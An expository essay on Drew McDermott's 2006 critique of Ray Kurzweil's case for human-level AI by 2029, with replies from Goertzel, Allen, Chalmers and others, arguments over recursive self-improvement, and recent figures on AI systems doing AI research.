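# Drew McDermott's 2006 critique of Ray Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI

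## Kurzweil's argument that human-level AI will arrive by 2029

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecasts that human-level AI, a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, will arrive by 2029. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott reviewed the book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) and did not think Kurzweil had made the case. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to both of them in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007).

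Kurzweil is an inventor who became known for pattern-recognition programs that read print and transcribe speech. He calls human-level AI "strong AI" and uses the Turing test as the marker for it. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He uses "the Singularity" for a later period, around 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition.

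In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and the growth has survived several changes of technology.
2. Researchers can estimate how much computing a human brain does, and the trend will make that much computing cheap by about 2020.
3. Brain scanning also improves exponentially.
4. Good enough scans will let scientists work out how each region of the brain does its job. Kurzweil calls this knowledge "the software of intelligence".
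5. Engineers will run that software on the cheap hardware, and a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029.
6. Computing power will go on growing, and by 2045 machine intelligence will so far exceed today's human intelligence that the Singularity follows.

Most people remember the computing trend. The 2029 date depends more heavily on the claim that scans will produce understanding.

### The law of accelerating returns

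Kurzweil claims that information technologies improve exponentially, with new technologies taking over when old ones reach their limits. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), he explained the mechanism by comparing it to biological evolution. In both, a process develops a capability and then uses it to build the next stage, which therefore comes sooner. For example, chip designers use current computers to design the next generation.

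Kurzweil counts five computing technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. On this view, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a flat chip, is only the latest part of a much longer trend, which can continue after the shrinking stops. In 2005 he put the doubling time for the power of information technologies at about a year. He thought the doubling time was itself getting shorter, because a successful industry attracts more money for research.

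Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to illustrate why he thinks experts get such forecasts wrong. He writes that in 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and the project had fifteen years to transcribe all of it. At that pace, the work would take ten thousand years. If output doubles each year, the running total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on) passes 10,000 in the fourteenth year.

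Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict which company or design will win, but he argues that the overall trend is predictable, just as the temperature and pressure of a gas are predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. He also concedes that exponential growth usually stops, as it does when rabbits reach a new continent and eventually run out of food, but he thinks the ceiling for computing is very high. He estimates that a one-kilogram computer that runs cool could perform up to about 10⁴² calculations per second, which is 10²⁶ times his figure for a brain.

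A high ceiling leaves room for growth, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will invent the next technology on time. Kurzweil relies on the track record of the previous five technologies to predict that someone will.

### How much computing a brain does

To get from a trend to a date he needs a target, and he measures it in calculations per second. He collects three estimates, each of which starts from a piece of the nervous system that somebody has modelled and scales up to the whole brain:

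- **The retina.** The roboticist Hans Moravec reckoned that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to do the same job once. That makes 10⁹ instructions per second for 0.02 grams of tissue. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10¹⁴.
- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who builds models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Multiply by 1,000 and the answer is again about 10¹⁴.
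- **The cerebellum.** A simulation of 10⁴ neurons at the University of Texas needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons that comes to 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be safe, and he takes the agreement between the three estimates as a sign that the method works. The agreement is some evidence, but all three estimates depend on the rest of the brain doing about as much computing, per gram or per neuron, as the modeled part. The modeled parts handle sight, hearing and movement, and none of them handles language or planning.

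The 10¹⁶ figure is for matching what the brain's regions do, using whatever method takes the least computation. Brain emulation, which Kurzweil calls "uploading", means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer, and it takes more computation. Kurzweil estimates how much from about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Each connection resets in five milliseconds, which allows around 10¹⁶ signals per second across the brain. Modelling each signal properly takes about 10³ calculations, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

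| Goal | Calculations per second | When $1,000 buys it, according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's functions | 10¹⁶ | 2025 on the plain trend, about 2020 with shortcuts |
| Brain emulation | 10¹⁹ | Early 2030s |

The shortcuts are special-purpose chips and the idle capacity of other people's computers on the Internet.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out. He expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expects the world to be spending $10¹² a year on computing by then, which is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add about 10²⁶ calculations per second. That equals his estimate for all living human brains together (10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each). By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second,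 so a single year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all of today's human brains.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds this threshold puzzling. If producing humanity's worth of computing every year in the early 2030s is not disruptive enough to count, it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion times that much. The calculation also does not include software.

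The dates also don't fit one smooth curve. A personal computer in 2005 performed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, so reaching 10¹⁶ in 2025 takes about 23 doublings in 20 years, close to the yearly doubling Kurzweil describes. Reaching 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s takes only about three more doublings, over five years or more. Reaching 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s then takes thirty doublings in little more than a decade. The shortcuts explain part of this, since he thinks that with them $1,000 might buy 10²⁰ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the emulation date in the table depends on them. Still, it seems wise to treat any single date as uncertain by several years.

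### What a mistake would cost

The main strength of the hardware half of the argument is that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would not delay the result much. If matching the brain's functions takes the full 10¹⁹ calculations per second, Kurzweil's target is too low by a factor of 1,000. Making up the difference takes about ten doublings of computing power, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is ten years if computing power doubles every year, and twenty if it doubles every two years. Kurzweil's own figure is about eight years, because he expects the doublings to speed up.

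| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay if power doubles yearly | Delay if it doubles every two years | Delay according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | about 8 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 40 years | about 15 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 years | 60 years | about 21 years |

By Kurzweil's reasoning, if the brain were a thousand times more complicated than he believes, the necessary hardware would arrive a decade or two later than he predicts.

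The 2029 date also leaves room for error. Kurzweil expected the hardware by about 2020 and allowed roughly another decade for the software. With computing power doubling every year, the hardware estimate could be off by a factor of about 500 and the hardware would still arrive by 2029. On the plain trend, the hardware arrives in 2025, which leaves four doublings and room for only a 16-fold error. The first human-level AI also doesn't have to run on a $1,000 machine, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2010.

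If Kurzweil underestimates how hard it is to understand the brain, the delay can't be calculated, because there is no doubling time for understanding. Neuroscientists with a perfect scan of a brain region might still need two years or eighty to work out how it functions, and they couldn't predict which from the curves in Kurzweil's book. The closest figure he gives is an estimate that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. At that rate, a thousandfold shortfall would take sixty years to make up, but the estimate covers only how quickly people write software once they know what it should do.

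### Why he relies on brain scanning

Kurzweil argues that human-level AI requires both enough computing power and an understanding of the software of intelligence, though people often reduce his argument to computing power alone. He calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and understanding the software "even more critical". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that many observers already accepted the hardware forecast, and that whether the software would be there was more controversial.

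The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had complained that people like Kurzweil assume somebody will somehow figure out the software. Kurzweil's reply is brain scanning, and it is a better one than it may first appear. Even if every AI method known in 2005 was a dead end, human brains would still produce human intelligence, and anyone with good enough instruments could look inside them. Kurzweil thinks the eventual toolkit will mix methods taken from the brain, methods loosely inspired by it and methods unrelated to it. He uses scanning to show that at least one path exists if the others fail.

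Kurzweil argues that brain scanning and modeling are advancing fast enough to produce human-level AI by 2029. He says that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning double every year, and that working models already exist for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicts that in the 2020s microscopic robots will travel through the capillaries and scan the brain from within. He expects effective software models of human intelligence by the middle of that decade.

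Kurzweil also argues that the brain's design is simpler than the brain itself. The human genome, after compression, holds about 30 to 100 million bytes of unique information, and only some of that describes the brain. The grown brain contains vastly more information, but the extra comes from repetition, randomness during growth, and experience. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and development repeats it billions of times. Kurzweil concludes that the brain's complexity is of a kind engineers can already handle. The genome's size does limit how long the design can be, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to work out from that design what the brain does and why.

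Kurzweil's argument from pace has a similar gap. He shows that scanner resolution and database size are doubling, and infers that understanding will keep up because researchers have so far turned new data into models quickly. AI Impacts points out that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive in time. The 2029 date therefore seems much less like the result of a calculation than his hardware dates do.

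Kurzweil thinks that copying a brain without understanding it is unlikely to work, because a scan records a huge number of details and nobody can tell which of them matter without a theory. Nobody would know, for example, which molecules at a synapse matter, or whether their quantity, position or shape is important. He would test such a theory by using it to build a simulation of human intelligence that passes the Turing test. He therefore expects human-level AI first, in 2029, and brain emulation by the end of the 2030s. This order bears on McDermott's objection that copying a brain does not explain intelligence, since Kurzweil promises an explanation before any brain is copied.

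Kurzweil presented this argument to AI researchers on 15 July 2006, in an invited talk where he said they could be confident that an AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. He spoke at a gathering of fellows of AAAI, the field's main American society, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dartmouth College also held AI@50 that July to mark fifty years since the conference there that officially started the field.

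Kurzweil showed the audience the same curves for chips, DNA sequencing and the Internet, and described a simulation of the cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. He named AI research itself as a source for the design of intelligent machines, along with reverse engineering of the brain and the study of human performance. According to the notes, which are terse, he also admitted that brain science had not supplied much information yet, but said that people who used what there was, without understanding how it worked, were getting good results.

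## McDermott's objection that copying a brain does not explain intelligence

Drew McDermott (1949–2022) was an AI researcher who, by 2006, had spent about thirty years working on getting machines to plan. He led the group that wrote the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for telling a planning program which actions are available and what each one changes.

McDermott also had a history of attacking ideas he had once supported. In the early 1980s he did pioneering work on non-monotonic logic, which lets a program draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when it learns more. He and Steve Hanks then found a simple story that these logics got wrong, now called the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while and fires it at a victim. The program's default rule is that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so it should conclude that the gun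 stays loaded and the victim dies. But the logic also allows a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives. Each story breaks the default rule exactly once, so the logic does not favor the sensible one.

McDermott drew on this result in *A critique of pure reason* (1987), an attack on the "logicist" school of AI. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, describes the target as the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the paper, lists McDermott among those who had held that view. In another commentary, *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), David Israel mentions the ex-Communist who hates Communism more than any born conservative does, but grants that McDermott is too reasonable to fit that description fully.

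McDermott's book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001) gives a computational account of consciousness. He had been interested in the subject since childhood, when he realised that "electronic brains" have no part that does the thinking, and that biological brains probably don't either. So he shared one of Kurzweil's main assumptions, that a machine could in principle have a mind. Proudfoot and Copeland (2012), in *AI's New Promise*, mention him when discussing AI researchers who are optimistic about thinking machines but reject Kurzweil's extrapolations, and report his worry that AI researchers hurt their field by overhyping its prospects. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counts McDermott as a wholehearted sceptic, but about runaway growth of machine intelligence far past the human level, which is a separate matter from human-level AI.

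The review, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 170, issue 18, pages 1227–1233. Goertzel's reply appeared in the next volume. The discussion below takes McDermott's objections from that reply, which quotes him, rather than from the review itself.

### Proof and likelihood

McDermott's most general complaint is that Kurzweil hasn't proved his case. Goertzel answers that Kurzweil never offered a proof, only an argument that the Singularity is likely.

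Goertzel's own complaint is that Kurzweil gives dates without confidence intervals. According to a summary of the reply by Proulx (2007), his reason is that people tend to be overconfident. When uncertainty is this large, Goertzel prefers to have teams of experts work out several specific futures in detail. His own list includes slow and steady progress, dead ends, and several kinds of Singularity, some of them grim.

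Goertzel is right that nobody can prove a forecast of this kind, and demanding proof would also rule out the forecast that human-level AI is centuries away. But his point about confidence intervals weakens Kurzweil's argument more than he seems to intend. The argument for the 2029 date has five steps. If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% per step, it is about 33%. Other routes to AI would raise the odds, since a machine could pass the Turing test by 2029 even if the brain-scanning argument fails. Even so, a reader could find every step plausible and still think the date more likely wrong than right.

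### Whether better scans would lead to understanding

McDermott next objects to the weakest of those steps. He argues that better scanning helps only if scientists also come to understand what neurons compute, and that the prospect of better scanners is weak evidence that they will. Proudfoot and Copeland quote him making a similar point, that however detailed your picture of the inside of a brain, "you wouldn't know which details were important". They don't say where he made it. They ask whether a scan should capture neurons, the microtubules inside them, or individual atoms, and answer that no one knows.

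If a photograph of a calculator's chip showed every transistor, an engineer who knew how transistors behave could build a working copy without working out how the chip does division. Without knowing how transistors behave, the engineer couldn't even build the copy. To understand a brain from a scan, neuroscientists would have to find out both what each cell does with the signals it receives and what the cells accomplish together.

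Goertzel answers that researchers can freely observe and alter a working brain emulation, so understanding should follow within years or decades. In a living brain, researchers can record from only a small fraction of the neurons, and they can't restore the brain to an earlier state. In an emulation, they could record everything, save the state, delete one connection, run the same minute again and compare the two runs. Chalmers makes the same argument against another critic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander. Chalmers writes that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that the theory could come later from experiments on the emulation.

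This is a good reply about what the cells accomplish together, but it doesn't help with what each cell does, which researchers have to know before they have an emulation to experiment on. Learning that could take until the end of this century, when Chalmers guesses that scientists will simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allows another century for the rest of the neuron's inner structure and the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are rough, and he mentions a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom which suggests that emulation might be possible within decades. But Chalmers was defending the claim that AI will arrive within centuries, while Kurzweil's argument needs it by 2029.

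"Years or decades" also seems optimistic for the second stage. Engineers can already read and change every number in any artificial neural network, but they still only partly understand large networks.

Goertzel's defence also misstates Kurzweil's route. Proulx reports that Goertzel summarises it as scanning brains, building emulations, studying the emulations, and then creating AI systems that can improve themselves. But Kurzweil's book puts the understanding before any emulation. Goertzel is therefore defending a route that Kurzweil thought unlikely to work, and McDermott's objection still applies to the one Kurzweil proposed.

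Kurzweil offers medical implants, as well as working models of brain regions, as evidence that understanding is keeping up. In *celebrating* (2020), the essays he reprinted for the book's fifteenth anniversary, he describes an implant for Parkinson's disease that he says replaces the cortical neurons the disease destroys.

The Parkinson's example doesn't support Kurzweil's argument. The disease mainly kills dopamine-producing cells deep in the brain, not in the cortex, and the implant sends regular electrical pulses into a nearby region without replacing the dead cells' function. Many patients improve a great deal, and neurologists still disagree about why. If anything, the implant shows that engineers can get a good result without being able to explain it. The models of brain regions are better evidence, but the number of models doesn't show how quickly researchers will model the remaining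 regions.

McDermott has the stronger argument here, so the brain-scanning curves give little reason to expect human-level AI by 2029. His objection doesn't make it unlikely by then, because engineers might get there by methods that draw little on the brain.

### What a perfect copy would show

McDermott also makes the stranger claim that even producing a perfect duplicate of a person, who thinks and talks just as the original does, would not confirm AI.

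The claim makes sense if "AI" means a theory about minds and not a kind of machine. The theory is computationalism, and it has two clauses:

1. A creature has a computational state, which somebody could describe without mentioning the creature's physical material.
2. That computational state fully determines the creature's mental state.

Computationalists think that minds are like chess games. A player can write down the state of a game without mentioning whether the pieces are wood or plastic, and that record determines which moves are legal.

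Now suppose that the duplicate is biological and matches the original cell for cell. If people have computational states, the duplicate has the right one, but it also has the same chemistry, electrical fields and all other properties. Its success therefore doesn't show which property mattered, and it fits computationalism and the view that minds depend on the special chemistry of living tissue equally well.

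A duplicate that runs on a computer would be better evidence, since it contains no living tissue, but it still wouldn't settle the first clause. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers without concluding that storms compute anything. Similarly, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain's chemistry might behave correctly even if the brain has no meaningful computational state. Proudfoot and Copeland raise the possibility that the brain is a "spongy swamp of chemical interactions" that mostly can't be described as computation.

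The second clause is harder still, because observers see only behaviour. Kurzweil proposes to check a copy of himself with a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the copy from the original. In reply, Proudfoot and Copeland imagine an actor who spends the last ten years of his life studying Kurzweil and then has himself uploaded. The actor's upload might well pass the test, though it is a copy of the wrong man. Kurzweil concedes that nobody can build a consciousness detector without built-in philosophical assumptions. If mental states include conscious experience, he already agrees with McDermott that a convincing copy would not settle the second clause.

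Goertzel's point about experiments works better here than against the understanding objection, because here McDermott grants that the copy exists. Researchers could gradually remove the simulated chemistry from an emulation, keeping only the pattern of signals, and check whether the person still remembered and reasoned as before. They would first have to decide whether it was acceptable to do this to something that might be a person. If nothing changed, that would be strong evidence that memory and reasoning depend on the signals, and much stronger evidence than the untouched copy provides. McDermott's claim still holds for the copy alone, but it probably would not hold after researchers had experimented on the copy for a few years.

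More importantly, the duplication objection does not affect Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will perform at the human level by 2029. It concerns only the scientific question of whether anyone understands intelligence. If a duplicate could hold a conversation, write software and run a company, human-level AI would have arrived, even if no scientist could say why the duplicate worked. Farmers similarly bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone had heard of genes. The understanding objection affects the forecast as well as the science, because Kurzweil's plan for building the machine requires an explanation of intelligence first.

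### Paul Allen's version and Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil doesn't seem to have published a reply to McDermott, although he answered many other critics, including the writer Kevin Kelly, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), and Kevin Shapiro, whose review of the book he disputed in a letter to the magazine *Commentary*. Kurzweil and McDermott both later wrote for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's work, but they don't appear to have engaged each other there. McDermott's *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) appeared in the first issue. Kurzweil's piece appeared in the second, and the guest editor, Awret, describes it in *Introduction* (2012) as dealing with consciousness and brain enhancement.

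The closest thing to an answer to McDermott's objection comes from an exchange in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. The article doesn't depend on McDermott's review, but much of it makes the same objection about understanding at greater length.

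AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs software, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three will take longer than Kurzweil expects. In their view, duplicating a brain still requires understanding it, because a scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They compare this to simulating a bird in flight, for which "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient", as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes them. The programmer also has to know how the parts function together.

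They also give a reason to expect understanding to come slowly, which they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. Suppose each new level of detail takes twice as much work as the one before. Then a research effort that doubles every year uncovers only about one new level a year. The tools and data would grow exponentially, as Kurzweil says, but understanding would grow only linearly.

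Allen and Greaves don't measure how much the brake slows progress, though. Their evidence is that neuroscience has advanced in unpredictable jumps, such as the discovery of long-term potentiation, in which connections between neurons grow stronger with use. But irregular progress can still be fast on average.

Kurzweil replied within about a week, complaining in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had cited only an essay from 2001. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), reprints long extracts from the rest of his reply. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's work until they don't. Kurzweil answered, as he had in his book, that new technologies take over from old ones. This is a fair defence of the trend in computing power, but another part of his argument needed defending more.

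Kurzweil's reply about the brain is more relevant. Allen had claimed that every structure and neural circuit is unique, which Kurzweil called impossible because the genome is far too small to hold such a design. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms and said that AI systems can learn from experience as brains do. This is a good answer, though a limited one, because an engineer who wants a machine that learns needs the design and the learning rule and doesn't need to decode everything a particular adult has learned. The blog's author objects that Kurzweil shouldn't confuse the cerebellum, which has billions of repeated patterns, with the more complex cerebrum.

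Kurzweil also said that Allen had misdescribed his plan as simulating a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding what it does. Kurzweil proposed that scientists learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then use the methods they found to guide AI research. He wrote that he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI".

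Kurzweil agrees with McDermott's main premise that a scan without understanding is not enough. He also requires less from neuroscience here than he sometimes does in the book. If AI researchers need only some useful hints from the brain, a partial explanation is enough, and the complexity brake matters less. But then the date depends mostly on how fast AI research moves, which has little to do with the curves for scanner resolution.

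The remaining dispute is about speed. AI Impacts finds that Allen and Greaves give too little support for their claims about the pace of progress, and that judging those claims would require comparable measures of how far brain science and AI have come and how quickly they are advancing. It makes much the same criticism of Kurzweil.

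## The dispute over machines that improve themselves

The second half of McDermott's review is about the step from human-level AI to the Singularity, which Kurzweil expects around 2045. McDermott calls machine intelligence far beyond the human level "superstrong AI". The usual route to it is self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can.

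McDermott has two objections to this step, and Goertzel's reply answers both.

### The charge of circularity

McDermott objects that the argument goes in a circle, because machines can't do the clever redesigning until they have already passed the human level.

Kurzweil's plan has weaknesses, but it isn't circular, because he expects human engineers to bring machines to the human level using what they learn from brain scans. McDermott would be right if the claim were that machines will reach that level by redesigning themselves, since they would then need human-level design skills to acquire human-level skills.

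McDermott could answer that a machine at the human level still hasn't surpassed it, so nobody has explained the next step up. This gap looks small, because if researchers build a machine that is as good at AI research as they are, it can do whatever they would have done next. Its owners can also run thousands of copies day and night.

The objection also assumes that a machine needs all-round human ability before it can help much. Chalmers points out that self-improvement could in principle start from a system far below human intelligence overall, if it is good enough at designing its successor. He suggests programming as a skill that might make this possible, though in 2010 he thought it wasn't obvious that any system less intelligent than people could do it. AI systems now write most of the code at one leading AI company, so McDermott's assumption looks weaker than it did in 2006.

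### Improvement without limit

McDermott also objects to the claim that machines will improve "without limit". He thinks it assumes that there are general principles of intelligence that could guide AI designers as Bernoulli's principle guides wing designers. The pressure in a moving fluid falls where the fluid speeds up, so an engineer who knows how fast air flows above and below a wing can calculate the lift, even for a wing that nobody has built. Without similar principles for minds, an AI designer might have to rely on trial and error.

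Goertzel replies that nobody needs a universal theory. In a chain of minds, M1 could know just enough to build M2, M2 just enough to build M3, and so on, without any of them understanding intelligence in general. Goertzel says the scientific community already works this way. For example, the physicists of 1850 couldn't have done the physics of 1950, but they knew enough to teach the people who came next.

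Goertzel seems right that a theory of intelligence isn't necessary, since evolution produced wings without any knowledge of fluids. A theory wouldn't guarantee unlimited improvement either. Engineers can use aerodynamics to work out the limits of any wing as well as what a good one can do, and a complete theory of intelligence might likewise include a limit.

But describing a series of machines, each designed by the one before, doesn't prove that each machine could build the next. M7 might know just enough to build an M8 that is barely better, or too little to build one at all. Chalmers recalls a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who applied Good's reasoning to teaching. If people could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without such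 an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the brain's capacity may set a limit. He adds that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects.

The scientific community is also a weaker example than Goertzel suggests. It has grown greatly since 1850, so some of its progress comes from having more scientists, and it's hard to say how much comes from each generation being better at research than the last.

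### Shrinking gains

McDermott returned to the subject six years later, in a response to Chalmers's 2010 paper. Chalmers had set out the case for superstrong AI in three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superstrong AI, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

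Each premise carries the condition that nothing stops the process, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system.

Chalmers supports premise 2 with the idea of an "extendible method", which he defines as one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation on its own probably doesn't, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Premise 3 depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems.

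McDermott responds that the argument for premise 3 is unsound. Chalmers quotes him as saying that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on grows with every term but never exceeds 2. Chalmers had himself described a similar case, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started, whereas a 10% gain in every generation would make them 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations.

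Chalmers answers that his definitions rule out the shrinking series. He defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI above the human level and its creator. A system counts as the next member of the sequence only if it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ, so the sequence can't level off.

This answers the complaint about logic, but Chalmers can't make such systems exist by defining them. He says a critic can still question the premise that each system will be able to build the next, and he names the proportionality thesis as the key issue. His evidence for it is suggestive but thin. He notes that small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is the difference between an average person and Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had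 happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this reasoning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad objects that Chalmers gives evidence that the thesis holds at some points in time, but the argument needs it to hold at all of them. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. The first objection is slightly too demanding, because Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for the steps it takes to reach superstrong AI. But at 10% a step that could be around 49 steps, and comparing Turing with an average person gives little evidence that the thesis would still hold at the fortieth.

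Chalmers argues that even if human intelligence is close to the best possible design, a machine could run the same design much faster. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so this would require hundreds of human-level minds running about 160 million times as fast as people do. According to Chalmers, McDermott allows that there could be hundreds of AI systems above the human level. The dispute would then be mostly about hardware, where Kurzweil's case is stronger.

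McDermott's converging sum also appears in an argument for very fast progress, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If doubling computer speed takes two years of work, and the AI systems doing the work run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The total time never exceeds four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this well before computer speed became infinite. Growth levels off if the gains shrink, but becomes explosive if they stay as large and arrive faster each time.

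### The argument from P ≠ NP

McDermott also attacked extendible methods directly. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, argues that there are none in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, anyone can check a finished school timetable for clashes, but finding one without any may take a computer an impractically long time. Timetabling is "NP-complete", which means that a quick method for it would yield quick methods for everything else in NP, and P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

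In McDermott's formal version of an extendible method, each round of improvement must produce a program that quickly solves all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size grows each round. If the rounds were also quick, anyone with a huge timetabling problem could solve it quickly by running enough rounds and using the resulting program. So if P ≠ NP, no such method with quick rounds exists.

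Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answer this in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agree that P probably doesn't equal NP. But they point out that self-improvement only has to produce programs that vastly outperform people, and such programs don't have to solve every problem in an NP-complete class, which people can't do either. Muehlhauser reported that he sent McDermott the rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it.

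The rebuttal doesn't address the shrinking gains, and Muehlhauser said that it didn't cover everything he disagreed with in McDermott's paper. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answers that he uses extendible methods only to get slightly past the human level, which requires only a small extension. He expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods after that.

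### AI systems doing AI research

In 2012 neither side had much evidence about what AI systems could contribute to building their successors, but now there is a good deal.

AI systems already do much of the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that nearly everyone he meets at leading AI labs now codes entirely through AI systems. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as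 without it, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

AI systems also do well at research when somebody else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

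The results are much worse when the agents have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each question. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1.

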